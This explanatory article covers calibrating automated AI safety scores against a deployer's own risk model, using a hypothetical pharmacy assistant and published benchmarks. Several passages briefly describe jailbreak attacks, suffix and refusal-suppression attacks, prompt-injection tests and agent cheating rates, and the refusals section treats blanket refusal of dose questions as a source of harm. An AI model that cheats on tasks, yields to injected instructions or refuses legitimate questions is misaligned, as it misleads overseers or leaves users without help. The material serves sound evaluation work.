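# Calibrating automated AI safety scores against a deployer's own risk model

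## What an automated safety score measures

An automated safety score is a number that software computes from an AI system's responses to test inputs and that people interpret as a measure of the system's safety. Most are simple percentages. If a program labels 40 of a system's answers to 1,000 test requests harmful, the score is 4 per cent. Announcements that a new model is safer than the last usually rest on such scores. Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests that somebody built.

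Deployers use such scores as well as developers. A deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system into use and answers for what it does there, and it often has little else to go on. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice about draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, counts deployers among its main readers. It recommends automated tests especially to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but warns that these tests cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre, lists several provisions of the EU AI Act that also rely on benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as a set of test data together with a metric, which a research community shares to compare models.

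### From a harm to a number

A hypothetical pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about medicines. It worries that someone will take a dangerous dose on the assistant's advice. The chain cannot observe this harm directly, because the customer is at home, the injury may take days to appear, and the chain may never hear of it. So it measures a proxy, something easier to observe than the harm.

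A deployer worried about injuries from wrong doses first has to write a definition of an unacceptable response, such as any response that states a dose above the maximum on the package leaflet. A response that meets this definition counts as a failure. The definition covers only what the response says, so failures and injuries don't always coincide. A customer may read a failing response but check the leaflet anyway, and a customer with damaged kidneys may be harmed by a dose that the leaflet allows.

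Then somebody writes test prompts to stand in for the questions that customers will ask. An engineer runs the assistant on them with particular settings, and that run stands in for the live product. A judge, meaning a classifier or language model that labels each response as failing or passing, stands in for the written definition. Finally, the software averages the labels, combining different kinds of mistakes into one number called the *flagged rate*, the share of responses that the judge labels as failures. The chain would rather know the *failure rate*, the share that really are failures, and would most like to know how many customers come to harm.

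*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) calls this structure a "proxy-of-a-proxy", in which test scenarios stand in for the abstract idea of safety, and outputs and numbers then stand in for the scenarios.

Social scientists have long worked with chains of this kind, because nobody can observe democracy or ideology directly either. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, borrows a four-level scheme from them. The top level is the background concept, a broad and often disputed idea (dangerous medical advice). The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition of that idea (a dose above the leaflet maximum). The third is the measurement instrument, which here includes the judge and the rule for adding up its labels, and the fourth is the measurement itself. The scheme is useful because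 it separates two arguments that people tend to have at once. A pharmacist can dispute the definition without knowing anything about machine learning, but whether the judge detects breaches of it is a technical question. If nobody writes the definition down, building the instrument still involves choosing one, but the pharmacist will not see it.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the same point in symbols. They write about jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a system comply with requests it should refuse, but the notation carries over. Let P be a prompt, R the system's response, and J(R; P) the judge's label, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Let s(R; P) be the verdict of an ideal expert who applies the intended definition perfectly. Then

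score = average of J(R; P) over the test prompts

target = expected value of s(R; P) over the distribution 𝒟 of prompts that matter

The score estimates the target, and it can be wrong because J differs from s or because the test prompts differ from 𝒟. Running more prompts of the same kind reduces random error but doesn't correct either of these differences. The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that s is a poor definition of unsafe behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining unsafe behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that definition without error and still produce a score unrelated to safety.

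Researchers often don't define harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left it to the model that did the judging, and 23 gave none. A paper could fall into more than one category.

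### Three kinds of score

The phrase "safety score" covers at least three different measurements.

Content scores measure how often a system produces harmful material. The test requests include malicious ones and innocent but risky ones, such as Anthropic's example of a user who asks for the right dose of a drug, which is the same problem the pharmacy faces. Capability scores measure whether a system could carry out a dangerous task, such as helping to design a weapon, so a higher score is worse. Content and capability scores can differ completely. Yu and colleagues point out that the 2019 model GPT-2 cannot produce a weapon design, so it would look harmless on a capability test whether or not anyone had trained it to refuse. Agent scores measure what a system does when it acts through tools over many steps, for instance how often it cheats to finish a task.

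Different kinds of scores often appear side by side. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of test results, shows 5.7 per cent for one recent model on chemical-weapons safeguards and 8.0 per cent on cheating. The first is the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds and the second is the share of agent runs that involved cheating, so it makes no sense to compare or average them. Some publishers keep the kinds separate. Google's model documentation reports content safety and advanced capabilities separately, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI measurement bodies, leaves both safeguard tests and agent tests out of its scope, noting that agents raise extra questions of method. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey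 of 373 studies, argues against combining capability and behaviour into a single safety score.

A deployer has to decide which kind is relevant to its own concern. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports cheating rates from 11 to 78 per cent across models on one agent benchmark and raises the question of how a business should interpret them. A pharmacy should probably give these rates very little weight if its assistant only answers questions, but they would start to matter if the assistant could also reorder prescriptions.

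### Judges, and the words for their errors

Most automated safety labels come from one of two kinds of judge. A *safety classifier* is a model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text, usually sorted into categories such as violence or self-harm. It reads a response, sometimes along with the request, and returns a verdict. Its training data and category list determine what it counts as harmful, and a user can do little to change either. A *prompted language model*, or "LLM-as-a-judge", is a general-purpose model given the exchange and written instructions for grading it. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used classifiers and 35 used prompted models, with some overlap. Fourteen used a cruder method, searching the response for stock refusal phrases and counting everything else as harmful. When one model in their tests was asked for fake news, it wrote an obvious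 joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false, which phrase matching counts as a successful attack.

The pharmacy's definition of failure depends on package leaflets, and a general safety classifier is unlikely to have learned it. The pharmacy can, however, include the definition in a prompted model's instructions. Many prompted judges return a grade, so someone must decide which grades count as failures. When Wan and colleagues counted one judge's grades of 3 or higher on a scale from 1 to 5, the flagged rate was 4.6 per cent. When they counted only grades of 5, as some published studies do, the same set of grades gave a rate of 1.3 per cent.

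Testers measure how often a judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with *reference labels*, which are careful verdicts by people on the same responses. Wan and colleagues did this with 1,040 responses from two older Llama models under attack. The first author labelled every response by hand and found 48 failures. The table compares those labels with the verdicts of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

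| | Failure (human label) | Acceptable (human label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Judge passes | 3 | 972 | 975 |
| Total | 48 | 992 | 1,040 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 45 of 48, or 94 per cent. *Specificity* is the share of acceptable responses that it passes, 972 of 992, or 98 per cent. Add the two, subtract one, and the result is *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Llama Guard 3 gets 0.92. (This J has nothing to do with the J that stood for the judge above; both letters are conventional.)

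Those are good figures, but nearly a third of the flags are false alarms, because acceptable responses outnumber failures by about twenty to one and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. The flagged rate is 6.3 per cent, against a failure rate of 4.6 per cent. A second classifier, OpenAI Moderation, missed 35 of the 48 failures and raised 45 false alarms, which gives it a Youden's J of about 0.23. Although it is much less accurate, its flagged rate of 5.6 per cent was closer to the failure rate, because its misses and false alarms partly cancelled out. No one could have known this from the score alone. These comparisons use one annotator's labels as the standard, which Wan and colleagues treat as an explicit reference point and not as ground truth.

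### What the existing benchmarks cover

A deployer looking for a ready-made score will find hundreds of benchmarks. Yu and colleagues examined 210. They searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences and a preprint library for papers whose titles or abstracts paired the word "benchmark" with a term such as safety, bias, privacy or red teaming, then read the abstracts to exclude irrelevant papers. Two team members coded ten items as a pilot and discussed their disagreements. The whole team then divided the material, and a second person checked each entry. They noticed no new patterns after about 160 benchmarks and continued to 210 to confirm this.

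To assess coverage, they sorted the benchmarks by whether testers were aware of a risk and whether they understood it. For 170 benchmarks (81 per cent), the makers had defined all the risks and chosen all the prompts in advance. Another 33 were designed to find new variants of risks that people already anticipate. Five covered problems that are well known in other fields but that safety testers tend to overlook, such as the drop in performance when real inputs differ from training data. Two were designed to find wholly unforeseen risks.

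Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79 per cent) reported a pass-or-fail proportion as their main or only result. Such a proportion gives equal weight to slightly overstating a dose of vitamin C and recommending a lethal amount of paracetamol. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished degrees of severity, and only 14 of those justified their grades by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The other 22 relied on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

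Of the benchmarks, 143 (68 per cent) used single-turn exchanges, with one question and one answer. Such tests don't cover a customer who asks about a medicine and mentions only in her fourth message that it is for a toddler.

Yu and colleagues seem right to describe their counts as indicative trends rather than precise measurements. They stopped collecting when new patterns stopped appearing, which is a sensible way to catalogue practices but a weaker basis for percentages than a random sample. Their scope was also broad enough to include fairness and privacy tests. But the imbalances are large enough that a few dozen miscoded entries would not reverse them.

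### Ranking systems and clearing one for use

*Calibration* here means working out how to convert a score into the quantity the deployer cares about. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Yu and colleagues compare safety scores to temperature scales, which physicists anchor to fixed points such as the freezing point of water. Most safety scores have no such anchor. If a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users do not necessarily encounter half as much harm, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to harm.

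An uncalibrated safety score can still rank systems correctly, as long as it rises whenever the harm rises. Similarly, a thermometer with no markings can show which of two rooms is warmer, but not whether a room is cold enough to store insulin. A deployer deciding about a single system needs to know whether the harm will stay below some level, which an uncalibrated score can't show.

In a real example, Wan and colleagues compared two attacks, one that appends a machine-generated string to the prompt and one that alters the model's internals to suppress refusal. All eight of their judges scored the second as far more effective, but for the same model the difference ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge. When the true difference is small, judges can even produce opposite rankings. Under the first attack, the human labels showed little difference between the two models,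 but one judge rated the older model as more vulnerable and another rated it as less vulnerable.

Even with a perfect judge, a score that ranks models would not be enough for a deployment decision, because test sets do not reflect how often people make each kind of request. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of requests for sexual content (81 per cent) and requests involving violence or extremism (85 per cent). Yu and colleagues multiplied the share it did not refuse by how often each kind of request appears in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. They estimated roughly 12 harmful responses per 1,000 queries for sexual content and 1.2 for violence or extremism. They caution that WildChat is not a representative sample, though a tenfold difference leaves some room for error. Weighting by frequency does not change how models rank within a category,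 so someone who only ranks them would not notice that it was missing.

Turning a score into a decision therefore takes several steps, and their order matters because a deployer that sees the score first will be tempted to set its standard just above that score.

1. Write down a *risk model*, an account of how use of the system leads to harm with a number or range for each step, and fix a *tolerance*, the most harm of a given kind that the deployer will accept in a period.
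2. Check the score's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures the property that its makers claim for it.
3. Label a sample of responses by hand. The responses that carry both a judge's label and a reference label form the *calibration set*, and they yield the judge's sensitivity and specificity.
4. Use those two figures to turn the flagged rate into an estimate of the failure rate.
5. Adjust that estimate for *exposure*, how often the deployer's own users bring the system into situations where the failure is possible.
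6. Estimate how much harm follows from a failure.
7. Work back from the tolerance to a *pass mark*, the flagged rate below which the deployer treats the system as within tolerance, and decide.
8. Watch for *drift*, a change over time in the relation between the score and the harm.

A deployer that relies on a score from a vendor or a public leaderboard has to answer the same questions, usually without access to the responses or the judge.

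## Writing down the risk model and the tolerance

A risk model begins as a list of harm scenarios, each describing how somebody's use of the system leads to somebody coming to harm. In the pharmacy chain's main scenario, a customer asks how much of a medicine to take, the assistant states a dose above the leaflet maximum, and the customer takes it and falls ill. The chain might add a scenario in which the assistant overlooks an interaction between two medicines, and another in which a customer describes overdose symptoms and the assistant fails to send her to hospital. *The Missing Variable* (2025), a paper on evaluating the risks of AI, traces this approach to a 1981 definition of risk as a set of triplets, each made up of an accident scenario, its likelihood, and the harm it could do.

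*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the two techniques engineers usually use to find scenarios. Fault tree analysis starts from a bad outcome and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it, while event tree analysis starts from an initial event and follows its branching consequences. If the chain worked back from "a customer has taken too much paracetamol", it would probably notice that people take a painkiller and a cold remedy without realising that both contain it.

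The list also has to include uses that the deployer doesn't intend. For example, someone might ask the pharmacy's assistant about maximum doses in order to hurt himself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

### The formula

Each scenario gets five factors:

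- N, the number of uses in a period
- e, the share of those uses in which the failure is possible
- f, the failure rate in those uses
- h, the chance that a failure leads to harm after every other safeguard has had its chance to work
- m, the size of the harm when it happens

Expected harm is their product, summed over the scenarios:

expected harm = Σ (N × e × f × h × m)

Murray and colleagues use a more general version, which multiplies the frequency with which a chain of events starts, the probability that it runs to its end, and the amount of harm that results. Here N × e is the frequency and f × h is the probability.

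The table fills in the factors for the pharmacy's main scenario. All the figures are invented.

| Factor | Pharmacy's value | What could inform it |
|---|---|---|
| N, uses | 200,000 conversations a month | Usage logs |
| e, share where the failure is possible | 5% (10,000 conversations about doses) | A sample of real conversations |
| f, failure rate | Unknown | The safety score |
| h, chance that a failure leads to harm | 1 in 200 (assumed) | Medical evidence, incident reports, expert judgement |
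| m, size of the harm | 1 injury | The deployer's definition of an injury |

A safety score can inform only f, and the deployer still has to correct the score for the judge's errors. Yu and colleagues use a shorter formula, in which expected harm is the benchmark failure rate times prevalence times severity. They note that current safety benchmarks supply only the failure rate.

Deployers can easily count a safeguard twice. Suppose the chain adds a filter that blocks most excessive doses before the customer sees them. If the engineers test the assistant with the filter on, f already includes the filter's effect, so they must leave it out of h. They should include it in h only if they test the assistant without the filter. The risk model should record whether the filter was on during testing.

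### The pharmacy's tolerated failure rate

The chain decides that it will accept at most one injury a month from wrong doses. To find the failure rate that this allows, set expected harm equal to the tolerance and solve for f:

f = 1 / (10,000 × 0.005) = 1 / 50 = 2%

At that rate, the assistant gives 200 wrong answers a month, and on average one of them injures someone. The 2 per cent is a rate of real failures, so it cannot yet be used as the pass mark for the flagged rate.

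The pharmacy chain in this example sets its tolerance at an average of one injury a month, so some months can have more. If injuries happen independently of one another, a chain running exactly at that tolerance would have no injuries in about 37 per cent of months and two or more in about 26 per cent. Managers who meant "hardly ever more than one in a month" would need a stricter standard. To have at most one injury in 95 per cent of months, they would have to bring the average down to about 0.36 injuries a month and the failure rate down to about 0.7 per cent.

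The deployer also reserves the whole tolerance for wrong doses. If it wanted a limit of one injury a month from all causes, and expected missed interactions to account for half of that limit, the tolerated failure rate for doses would drop to 1 per cent. Scenarios can be added up like this only when their harms share a unit. Injuries and leaked prescription records don't share one unless somebody decides how many leaks equal an injury, so setting a separate tolerance for each kind of harm is usually simpler.

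### Choosing a tolerance

The formula does not determine whether one injury a month is acceptable. In aviation, a regulator sets the acceptable rate. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule that failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. No regulator has set such a figure for pharmacy assistants, so the chain's managers set it themselves, although they benefit from the assistant and their customers suffer the injuries. That is a good reason to consult pharmacists, patients and the relevant regulator before setting the number, and to record who agreed to it.

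A deployer that states no risk tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make this point about AI developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. When the tolerance is left implicit, outsiders have difficulty examining it, and nobody can easily see when it loosens.

A deployer can choose a tolerance by comparing the system with whatever it replaces. *Safety*, a teaching text on safety engineering, gives the example of a pavement delivery robot, which people may accept as safe enough if it has far fewer accidents than human operators do. The pharmacy could estimate how many injuries result from its staff's telephone advice. It should compare totals as well as rates, because a free assistant available at night will attract questions that nobody would have telephoned about.

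The aviation rule limits harm per hour of flying, whereas the pharmacy's tolerance limits harm per month. If conversations double, a limit of one injury a month halves the tolerated failure rate to 1 per cent, while a limit of one injury per 10,000 dose questions leaves it at 2 per cent and allows twice as many injuries. Deployers with fast-growing products will find a per-question limit more comfortable, which is a reason to choose between the two early.

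**Average or worst-affected users.** An average can hide a group that bears most of the risk. Suppose that one dose question in twenty concerns a small child, and that a wrong answer injures 1 in 20 children but only about 1 in 380 other people. The average is still 1 in 200, and a 2 per cent failure rate still produces one injury a month. But half of the expected injuries fall on children, who account for only 5 per cent of the questions. To give a child the same risk per question as the average customer, the chain would have to keep the failure rate on children's doses to 0.2 per cent. It can do that only if it writes and tests a separate scenario for them.

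The risk model needs a separate scenario for harm from refusals, with its own factors. An assistant that declines every dose question never states an excessive dose, so its failure rate is zero, but its customers still have to decide how much to take. Suppose the assistant refused 4,000 of the 10,000 questions, and 1 in 2,000 of those customers guessed wrongly and came to harm. Refusals alone would then cause two injuries a month. These figures are also invented, but any deployer that counts only harmful answers will reward its engineers for making the system refuse more.

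Few safety benchmarks are built to catch this. Yu and colleagues come close with an illustrative test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems, which counts an inadequate response as a failure even if it contains nothing dangerous. They estimate that 4.2 per cent of teenagers' ChatGPT conversations about non-suicidal self-injury, roughly 100,000 a month, get a reply with too little empathy or understanding. They present this as possible exposure, not a count of teenagers harmed, and the grades from their language model exactly matched an expert's on 77 per cent of only 30 sampled items. The estimate is therefore weak, but the definition of failure is a useful example because a bare refusal would presumably score badly under it.

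### Numbers, ranges or categories

The 1 in 200 chance of injury in the pharmacy's model is less certain than it looks. If the true chance is anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the tolerated failure rate is anywhere from 10 per cent down to 0.5 per cent. By writing down the range, the chain can at least see which factor to investigate first.

Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each factor. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for every factor from its range and multiplies the values together, to produce a distribution of possible harm. A deployer could then state its tolerance as a small chance of exceeding a certain number of injuries. The distribution reflects the experts' uncertainty, but the simulation doesn't make their estimates more accurate.

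A cruder alternative is to round probabilities to the nearest order of magnitude, such as 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) explains that engineers often do this when they deal with hundreds or thousands of risks. Rounding suits a deployer with many scenarios and little data, because the rounded probabilities don't imply more precision than the data supports and can still be multiplied.

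Ordered categories such as "low", "medium" and "high" give the order of the levels but not the size of the gaps between them. A severity of 4 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 2, and Yu and colleagues found that many benchmarks with such scales never clarify how much worse one level is than the next. Predictions made in verbal categories are also hard to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage, which nobody can check, whereas a predicted tenfold increase should show up in the following years' figures. Categories are fine for sorting a first list of scenarios, but the scenarios that the launch decision depends on are worth estimating in numbers.

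### What AI developers have stated

The companies that build the most advanced models publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks, and a deployer might look to these for a worked tolerance. A 2025 scoring sheet by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, scored five of these companies out of 100 per cent on how they defined their risk tolerance.

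| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance defined at least in words | 25% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Tolerance given at least as scenarios with probabilities | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Tolerance given as severity times probability, both in numbers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Public consultation or guidance from regulators | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

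Only xAI scored anything for a fully numerical tolerance, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticised its framework for covering few risks and for not specifying what happens when the company breaches a threshold. The institute gave xAI 57 per cent on its combined mark for setting a tolerance, and gave the other four companies in the table less than 25 per cent. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and scored every one below 25 per cent on defining tolerances. The scores therefore depend a good deal on who does the marking, and perhaps on which version of a framework they read.

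A newer edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and evidence up to June 2026. Three of the companies now quantify severity. One of Anthropic's two frameworks refers to more than 50 deaths in a single incident or a billion dollars of damage, and xAI's refers to more than 100 deaths or a billion dollars. OpenAI's refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Meta describes its risk levels in words, and Google DeepMind distinguishes severe harm from significant harm without detailed definitions. The other four companies have published no framework of their own.

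None of the stated tolerances in the institute's comparison includes a numerical probability. xAI's phrase "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" comes closest. A severity figure alone shows what kind of event a company worries about, but not how often it would accept one. The pharmacy would be doing the same if it defined an injury but left out "one a month".

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to more than this. According to the institute's summary, they agree to set clear and measurable thresholds for how much of each systemic risk is acceptable, with safety margins for uncertainty. Developers have an excuse, since hardly any data exist on catastrophes caused by AI. A pharmacy has less of an excuse, because people take wrong doses often enough to be counted.

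### Whether multiplying probabilities makes sense

The formula belongs to *probabilistic risk assessment*, which engineers developed for systems such as nuclear plants. Some safety researchers think this approach is the wrong tool for AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety engineering for software-controlled systems. Leveson argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, because accidents arise from interactions among technology, people and institutions that a chain of events cannot adequately describe. Dobbe adds that a single probability combines many dangerous situations without anyone spelling them out or planning safeguards against them.

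One of his examples is the death of a Tesla driver in Florida in 2016. The car was on Autopilot and did not brake when a lorry crossed its path. Tesla first stressed that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. US accident investigators found that the system could not recognise such a crossing, and that its design also let the driver rely on it too much and stop paying attention for long periods. An analyst who multiplied the chance that the car misses a lorry by the chance that the driver misses it would have wrongly treated the two as independent, because Autopilot's design affected how closely the driver watched the road.

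The same thing could happen at the pharmacy. As the assistant improves, customers may stop checking the leaflet, so a wrong answer becomes more likely to injure someone. If that chance rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100 while the failure rate falls from 2 to 1 per cent, the chain still causes one injury a month, even though its safety score has improved by half.

Dobbe would start by specifying constraints, which are states the system must never enter, and who enforces them. For example, the pharmacy might require the assistant to state a dose only by quoting the leaflet. In his scheme, whoever enforces that rule needs a clear goal, the power to intervene, a view of what is happening and a sound understanding of the process. A pharmacist who cannot see the conversations fails the third condition, however low the assistant's failure rate is. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025)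 repeats the objection in response to an international scientific report on AI safety, arguing that the field mistakes model reliability for safety. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* likewise finds that even well-run model evaluations are insufficient on their own and calls for risk assessment of the whole setting.

Yu and colleagues reply that this complaint applies to every complex system that people operate, including nuclear plants and aircraft. Engineers in those fields know that their models are approximate and incomplete, but they still use the estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk, and then add safety margins and qualitative analysis.

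Their worked example estimates what a chatbot's copyright violations might cost a medium-sized platform. They take a 0.6 per cent failure rate from a benchmark, assume that 1 per cent of queries are relevant attacks, and put the chance that a violation leads to a claim at 0.2 per cent. With about 3.6 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. They had no figure for the share of queries that are copyright attacks, so they used the share for all attacks. They acknowledge that this probably overstates the risk, although it also leaves out people who ask for protected text without attempting an attack. A reader who disagrees with the 1 per cent figure can replace it and see how much the estimate changes.

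This answers the charge that such estimates are worthless, but not all of Dobbe's objection. Multiplication exposes the assumptions behind the scenarios on the list, but it doesn't reveal scenarios that nobody thought of or account for factors that change together. *The Missing Variable* proposes to build the interactions between people, technology and organisations into the quantitative evaluation, which would help with the second problem if anyone can estimate those interactions. Until then, it seems sensible to use Dobbe's kind of analysis to write the list and the constraints, and the formula to judge which scenarios matter most. The pharmacy's model can show that a 20 per cent failure rate, with ten expected injuries a month, is far outside the tolerance, but it is too rough to distinguish 1.8 per cent from 2.2 per cent.

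## Checking that the score measures the harm in question

The pharmacy chain's formula for expected harm needs a failure rate on dose questions. The formula will produce a result from any percentage, even one that measures something else, so the chain should check a score's construct validity before using it. Construct validity depends on the claim as much as on the test. A test of whether a model reproduces song lyrics may suit a music publisher, but it is no use to a pharmacy worried about doses.

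In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats AI safety evaluations as experiments and asks what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. A deployer can answer both questions with a series of checks, the first of which needs only the risk model and the test prompts.

### Covering the scenarios

Someone who knows the subject, here a pharmacist, reads the test prompts and assigns each one to a scenario in the risk model. The test fails the check if a scenario has no prompts, or if many prompts belong to no scenario. The table shows invented results for a fictional ready-made test of 500 medical prompts.

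| Scenario in the pharmacy's risk model | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Dose above the leaflet maximum, older children and adults | 60 |
| Dose above the leaflet maximum, small children | 0 |
| Missed interaction between two medicines | 90 |
| Overdose symptoms, customer not sent to hospital | 30 |
| Customer asks about maximum doses in order to hurt himself | 70 |
| Harm after the assistant refuses a dose question | 0 |
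| No scenario (diagnoses, forged prescriptions and so on) | 250 |

Suppose the assistant fails 12 of the 60 dose prompts and passes every other prompt. Its overall score is a 2.4 per cent failure rate, close to the 2 per cent the chain tolerates, but it fails 20 per cent of the dose prompts. The chain therefore needs a separate score for each scenario. It also has to write its own prompts to cover small children and refusals.

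Prompts can also cover the right subject in the wrong form. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's guidance on safety evaluations, published on 13 November 2026. A user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and the purpose is clear only from the whole conversation. Anthropic has a second model play the user and react to the answers. The system under test fails if any of its responses is inappropriate.

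The chain must also test the product that its customers will use. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a research grant programme, warns against testing a model through the programmers' interface to make claims about a consumer chatbot. According to *Protecting well being of users*, Anthropic ran its own suicide and self-harm tests without the standing instructions that Claude normally receives, because it wanted to see the model's underlying tendencies. That is reasonable for a developer, but the pharmacy's assistant has its own standing instructions and perhaps a filter, so the chain can't assume that the results apply to its assistant.

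### Adding up unlike behaviours

Even a well-chosen set of prompts can produce a misleading average if it combines behaviours that vary independently. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five safety tests. Four of the tests seem to measure much the same thing, a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which Stewart and colleagues call harmful refusal. They started from the principle that a test can measure a trait only if the trait exists. If harmful refusal is one trait, a model with more of it should do better on all the prompts, allowing for differences in difficulty.

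On three of the four tests, almost every model passed almost every prompt (average pass rates were between 92 and 94 per cent), so there was too little variation to study. Such a test can no longer rank models, but a high pass rate does not make them safe enough. A deployer that tolerates 2 per cent failures would worry about 6 per cent on prompts like its own. The remaining test, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67 per cent. Stewart and colleagues analysed 81 models' results on 398 of its prompts: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 that embedded a harmful request in a longer scenario, and 100 that asked for copyrighted text. Two language models graded the responses, and a response passed only if both gave it full marks.

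The analysis used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, each model i has an ability θᵢ, here its tendency to refuse, and each prompt j has a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, which describes how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones:

probability that model i passes prompt j = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Comparing raw pass rates would not show whether there is one trait, because one group of prompts may be harder than another. The formula accounts for difficulty separately, so if there is only one trait, a single θ for each model should predict its results about as well as several would.

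Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the pass-or-fail results, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They did this for five different splits of the data. The table gives the average *log-loss*, a penalty that is larger when a prediction is confidently wrong. The last column shows this average converted into the probability typically predicted for the result that occurred.

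| Abilities per model | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three: direct, embedded, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven, by subject of the request | 0.255 | 77% |

A three-ability model did better than a one-ability model in all five splits, so a single ability does not explain HarmBench scores. It is unclear from the data whether the right number is three, seven or something else.

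Copyright prompts account for much of the difference. A model's ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with its ability on embedded ones but at only 0.45 with its ability on copyright prompts. Stewart and colleagues sensibly suggest that this is because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. When they removed the copyright prompts, two abilities still predicted better than one, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. Someone who wants a rough ranking could probably combine the direct and embedded requests without losing much accuracy. But a quarter of the HarmBench score concerns copyright, which is not part of the pharmacy's risk model.

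Stewart and colleagues also examined whether models from different developers get different results on the same prompt when their overall ability is equal. OpenAI and Anthropic models differed on 13 prompts when ability was measured with a single HarmBench score, but on only one when it was measured with separate scores for the three kinds of prompt. The single score may therefore have created most of the apparent differences, although the researchers caution that the separate scores come from the same prompts and could have hidden real differences. They studied one release of one leaderboard, and HarmBench's own classifier might have graded the responses differently.

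An analysis like this needs results from dozens of models, so few deployers will run one. They can get most of the benefit by keeping a separate score for each scenario, so that good results on one cannot make up for bad results on another.

### Agreement with other measures of the same harm

If two tests measure the same harm, they should rank systems in roughly the same order. The pharmacy could check its dose prompts by having a second pharmacist write another set without seeing the first, then running both sets on several candidate models and comparing the rankings. If the rankings differ greatly, at least one set is measuring something other than wrong doses, or has too few prompts to rank the models reliably.

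Tests with similar names often fail this check. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks were completed by enough models for a proper comparison. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and decides which were unsafe. InjecAgent measures whether an agent resists instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Eighteen models had results on all three, and a different model came first on each.

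| Model | R-Judge (share of safe records recognised) | InjecAgent (resistance to attacks) | AgentHarm (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | **0.97** | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | **0.94** | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | **0.89** |

Higher is safer in every column, and bold marks the best of the 18. A company that chose its model by AgentHarm score would pick the one that did worst on this R-Judge measure. Each benchmark measures a different behaviour, so Wang and colleagues do not conclude that any of them is broken. Using one of them as a general "agent safety" score would be a mistake.

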